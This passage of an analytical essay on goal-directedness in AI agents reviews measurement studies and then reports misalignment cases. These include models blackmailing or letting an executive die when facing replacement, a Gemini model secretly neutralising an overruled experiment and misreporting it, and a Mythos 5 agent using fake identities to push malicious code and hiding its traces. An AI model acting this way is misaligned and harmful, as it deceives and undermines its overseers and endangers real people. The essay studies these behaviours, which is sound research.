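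The split also gives people some control, because developers can record every command, withdraw tools and add automatic checks. However, more control is moving into the model. When developers use reinforcement learning to train a model on long tasks with tools, the model learns when to stop, what to write down and how to recover from a mistake, decisions that used to be in code people could read. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* predicts that this shift will continue, because it should make agents more reliable on long tasks. It also warns that these agents may imitate human procedures less and exploit gaps in their rewards and checks more.

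Agents can already do long tasks. According to Levine, AI systems in 2019 succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person seconds. By May 2026, they succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person about sixteen hours. By the theorem on general agents, a system that could do such long tasks for every goal in its environment would have to contain an accurate world model. Real agents don't meet that condition, but their success on long and varied tasks is a reason to suspect that they have much of the information a planner would need.

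Language-model agents also fail in ways that a thermostat can't. Chen and colleagues describe agents that lose track of an earlier decision, declare a half-finished job done or drift away from the goal they were given. An agent's goal may be one sentence in a text that has since grown by thousands of words, whereas a thermostat's set point is a physical part of the device.

### Ability and effort

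An agent that fails at a task may lack the ability, or it may have the ability and not use it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as the tendency to use one's available resources and abilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it as

GD = (actual − random)/(possible − random)

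"Actual" is the model's average result on the task, "random" is the average result of acting at random, and "possible" is the average result the model would get if it fully used its abilities.

In one task, a model had to build the tallest tower it could by stacking two simulated blocks. The blocks were between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and the model could measure them any number of times, but each measurement had a random error of about 10%. Averaging 16 readings of an 8-centimetre block reduces the typical error from 0.8 to 0.2 centimetres. To find out how well each model could do, Everitt and colleagues first asked it only to estimate one block's height. They then simulated a builder that made errors of the same size and always picked the two blocks with the highest estimates.

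With five blocks to choose from, two random blocks make a tower of 15 centimetres on average, and the two tallest make one of 17.5. Suppose a model measures the blocks well enough to average 17.4 but averages only 16.8. Its score is (16.8 − 15)/(17.4 − 15) = 0.75. A less capable model that could average at most 16.8, and does, scores 1.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025. All of them took fewer measurements per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each one once. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building towers to a given design, but it did no better than other models when it also had to work out the design.

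The models' ranking stayed roughly the same across four tasks and did not closely follow their abilities, which suggests that goal-directedness, in this sense, is a fairly stable property of a model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash ranked highest. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but they were still well short of what it could have built.

The score does not separate feedback from planning, however. A working thermostat does everything it can to hold its temperature, so it would arguably score 1. The score also covers only the goal in the instructions. If training had taught a model to keep its answers short, the model might skip measurements and score low even though it was pursuing brevity very effectively. Everitt and colleagues recognise this problem and see a need to measure such background goals directly.

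### A useless key

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the behaviour of GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, and examined its internal representations as it moved through grids 7 to 15 squares wide. The model saw the whole grid as text and chose one step at a time. It chose worse steps on larger and more cluttered grids, but rotating a grid, reflecting it or swapping the start and the target made no significant difference.

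In one set of grids, a locked door blocked the way to the target, and the model had to fetch a key first. It did so in every run. The researchers then removed the door but left the key, which was now useless. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves took it toward the key.

This resembles the test in which rats stopped pressing a lever for spoiled food. When the key no longer had a purpose, the pick-up rate fell from 100% to 17%, so the model had fetched it mostly for that purpose. The remaining 17% looks more like habit. Arghal and colleagues suggest it may come from training data about games, where picking up a key usually means progress. When they offered two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it, the model picked up the key 67% of the time. With the key present, it reached the target in 71% of runs, compared with 76% on the same grids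 without the key.

The researchers then trained probes to decode a map of the grid from the model's internal activity. The maps identified up to about three quarters of the squares correctly. On average, they placed the model and the target less than two squares from their true positions, but they were poor at showing walls. About 58% of the model's moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the decoded map, so many of its mistakes might come from a bad map rather than poor planning. Some of these matches could be luck, though, because on an open grid two of the four possible moves often lead along a shortest route.

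Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves all at once. Before the model had written any reasoning, the probe got the first move right 41.5% of the time and all of the first five right 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing five moves. After the reasoning, its accuracy rose to 66% on the first move but fell on sequences of five or more. The model seems to start with a vague plan for several moves, then concentrate on the next one.

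This is weaker evidence of planning than the Sokoban results. Arghal and colleagues replaced the model's activity with activity from a grid in which the target or the model was somewhere else. This changed the model's moves only when they replaced the activity in every layer at once, and only at the text describing the grid or just before the model's answer. They conclude that they have not yet established a causal link between the decoded information and the moves. They also did not test whether the model compares alternative routes.

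### Consistent and inconsistent errors

If a system is good at pursuing the wrong goal, its errors should have something in common. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked for this by giving models the same task many times and splitting their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the correct one. Variance measures how widely its results scatter around that average. The paper's main measure, error-incoherence, is the variance divided by the error. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its mistakes cancel out on average.

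For example, suppose two agents should each set a room to 20 degrees. In four runs, the first chooses 24 every time. Its average is 4 degrees too high, so its bias² is 16, its variance is 0 and its error-incoherence is 0. The second chooses 16, 24, 16 and 24. Its average is 20, so its bias is 0, its variance is 16 and its error-incoherence is 1. The average squared error is 16 in both cases, but only the first agent seems to have a set point of its own.

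Hägele and colleagues adapted this formula to each kind of task. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 models on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the more of their error came from inconsistency.

Harder questions take more reasoning, which could explain the result, so the researchers also compared different answers to the same question. Answers with more reasoning than usual for that question were still less consistent, even though they were about as accurate. The effect of model size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions. Their errors on the hardest questions were less consistent, but that trend was noisy.

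They also trained networks of different sizes to imitate, step by step, an algorithm that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, meaning that their ability to identify the right target improved faster than their ability to pursue it consistently.

Averaging ten independent answers cuts the variance to one tenth that of a single answer. An agent acting in the world usually can't average its actions this way, because it can't undo one and try again. The programming agents became less consistent the more actions they took, even though they received the results of their actions and could have used that feedback to correct random errors before they built up.

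Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. The objection is that inconsistent errors do not rule out consistent goals, since a chess player who always wants to win can lose in a different way every time.

The formula itself makes rare failures look incoherent. Suppose we score a run as 1 if the agent attacks someone and 0 if it doesn't, and the correct score is always 0. If the agent attacks in a fraction p of runs, the bias² is p² and the variance is p(1 − p), so the error-incoherence is 1 − p. An agent that attacks in one run out of five therefore scores 0.8, even if every step it takes during an attack serves the same goal.

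The tasks also had known correct answers, and Hägele and colleagues believe the models' training had rewarded roughly the right thing. They warn that where training rewards the wrong thing, consistent errors could become the main kind of error as models improve. Their results are good evidence about how models get difficult questions wrong, but much weaker evidence about whether a model that deceives someone is pursuing a goal.

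### Threats and conflicting goals

The best-known experiments on deliberate harm come from Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025). The researchers gave models simulated company tasks and the ability to send emails, but no ethical way to achieve their apparent goals. In some versions, the model learned that the company was about to replace it, and in others, its assigned goal conflicted with the company's goals. According to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), either condition was enough to produce harmful behaviour, and the models behaved ethically when the researchers removed both.

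This design is useful because it changes the model's reasons for acting without changing its abilities. A thermostat would not respond to either condition, since neither affects the temperature. The models must at least have used the information that a replacement was coming, but that information could lead to blackmail in two ways. A model might predict that the company will replace it unless it acts, and compare the outcomes. Or it might continue the text as a story, because machines facing replacement often fight back in stories. Removing the threat would stop the blackmail in either case.

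In the most extreme version, the model could let an executive die by cancelling an emergency alert. Fortune (2025) reported that most models did so when they faced both a threat of replacement and a conflict of goals, in a set-up that Anthropic itself called "extremely contrived". A commentary in Lawfare notes that one model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, always accepted its replacement, and argues that the threat of replacement and the incentive it creates for a goal-seeking system best explain the other models' behaviour, whether or not the models have real intentions.

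Newer models, at least Anthropic's, do much better on the original blackmail tests. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for new failures in models from six companies. They distinguish harmful compliance, in which a model carries out a harmful request, from agentic misalignment, in which it pursues its own motive against its instructions.

Their clearest case of agentic misalignment involved Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, working as a research assistant in a simulated AI laboratory. Gemini objected to a planned experiment because the experiment might remove another model's ability to report on itself, but the project lead overruled the objection. In its reasoning, Gemini wrote that cancelling the experiment would alert the team, who would probably restart it, so it needed to act subtly. It then secretly changed the experiment so that it had no effect,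 and reported that everything had gone normally. It admitted the change only when the project lead asked direct questions.

If the written reasoning is accurate, Gemini was planning. It considered one action, predicted how people would respond, rejected that action and chose another with a better predicted result. This required a model of its overseers, and the argument for power-seeking assumes that an agent has such a model. But Lynch and colleagues treat written reasoning cautiously because it may not reflect what produced the action. The case also involved no threat to Gemini, so self-preservation is not needed to explain the action.

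Gemini interfered in 19 of 20 runs, secretly in 11 of them. Eleven other models interfered secretly only once in 220 combined runs, although many interfered and told the team. These figures are not a reliable ranking of the models, because Lynch and colleagues searched for situations that would produce failures and adjusted this one while testing it on a few models, including Gemini. Gemini also wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that the situation might be a test.

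In a contrasting case of harmful compliance, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was helping a fictional founder close down a company. It sent investors a figure that the company's lawyer had not approved, left a suspicious payment to the founder out of a reply, and removed the payment from a record when the founder asked. It refused only when he asked it to rewrite the minutes of a board meeting. An assistant with no goal beyond the current request could have done all of this. In other runs of the scenario, GPT-5.5 recognised the fraud and either refused to help or warned the investors without telling the founder.

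### Attacks on real people

In July 2026, agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations during tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI was testing whether models could find a protected piece of data in a simulated computer network, with internet access turned on and the models' safeguards against cyberattacks turned off. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) found such action in 10 of 122 runs. Nine of these were among the 43 runs with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms. The other involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

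In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

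Some of these steps are hard to explain without planning. Researching a maintainer brings an agent no closer to the protected data unless it uses the information later. But AISI also describes a lot of trial and error, in which the agent kept trying one route after another. Mistakes in the set-up sometimes led it to believe the task had no permitted solution, although it also attacked in some runs where it had everything it needed.

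The agents showed little sign of self-preservation. AISI attributes the attacks to the agent's attempt to complete its task, and reports that no agent tried to break out of its test environment or attack AISI's own systems. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts and materials it left behind. Its work therefore affected later runs without any agent having to protect itself.

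Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests. The models had been told, wrongly, that they were in a simulation with no internet access, so they were acting on false information, like Levine's delivery drone with the mislabelled map. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

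That is a less convincing excuse for Mythos 5. In October, AISI (2026) published an investigation into why the model had attacked. For the technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the test in simulation and found that Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. While attacking, it often gave invalid arguments that the people were simulated. Models from other companies showed similar problems, though less strongly.

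Either habit or planning could explain why the model carried on with the attacks. Its answers to the direct questions concerned the side effects of an attack, not the value of its goal. A planner that gave a lot of weight to the protected data and little to the maintainer would also have carried on. In the rat experiment, the sign of habit is that the rat keeps pressing a lever for food it no longer wants. A closer equivalent for the model would be to tell it that the data no longer mattered and see whether it stopped.

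The models that followed Mythos 5 behaved better in the replays. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this came from better training or from the models detecting the test. The second explanation would be much less reassuring, because a model that behaves well only when it detects a test might behave differently in real use.

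Agents have also caused trouble outside tests. Lynch and colleagues describe an agent that published a personal attack on a volunteer software maintainer who had rejected its code, to pressure him into changing his mind. In the same month as the AISI incident, hundreds of AI agents took part in hacking Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. According to Levine, another AI agent, not a human, gave them the goal.

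The Hugging Face case shows how easily people or machines can retarget a language-model agent. Unlike a thermostat's dial, a line of text can set almost any goal, including one that a shutdown would interfere with. Such a goal would give a planner a reason to avoid being switched off, but this possibility doesn't establish that the agents in this incident tried to protect themselves.

### Goal-directedness and misbehaviour

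Everitt and colleagues describe excessive goal-directedness as a prerequisite for an AI system to use unethical means to reach a long-term goal. If so, we might expect models that score higher on their measure to misbehave more. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results are a small piece of evidence against this. It was one of the two most goal-directed models in their block-building tasks, and the only model that always accepted its replacement in Anthropic's emergency-alert scenario.

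Results from a single model can't settle the question. Working hard on an assigned task may also have little to do with resisting replacement, and a model that works hard at whatever its developers want might be less likely to resist. Everitt and colleagues left the predictive power of their measure to future work, which they think should ideally cover hundreds of tasks in dozens of areas.

A proper test would measure planning and goal-directedness on harmless tasks, then count how often the same models misbehave in unrelated situations, controlling for differences in ability. Even if the true correlation were 0.5, the test would need about 29 models to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% significance level. Lynch and colleagues compared 12 models in their laboratory scenario and ran each only 20 times, so the rate of misbehavior for any one model is uncertain.
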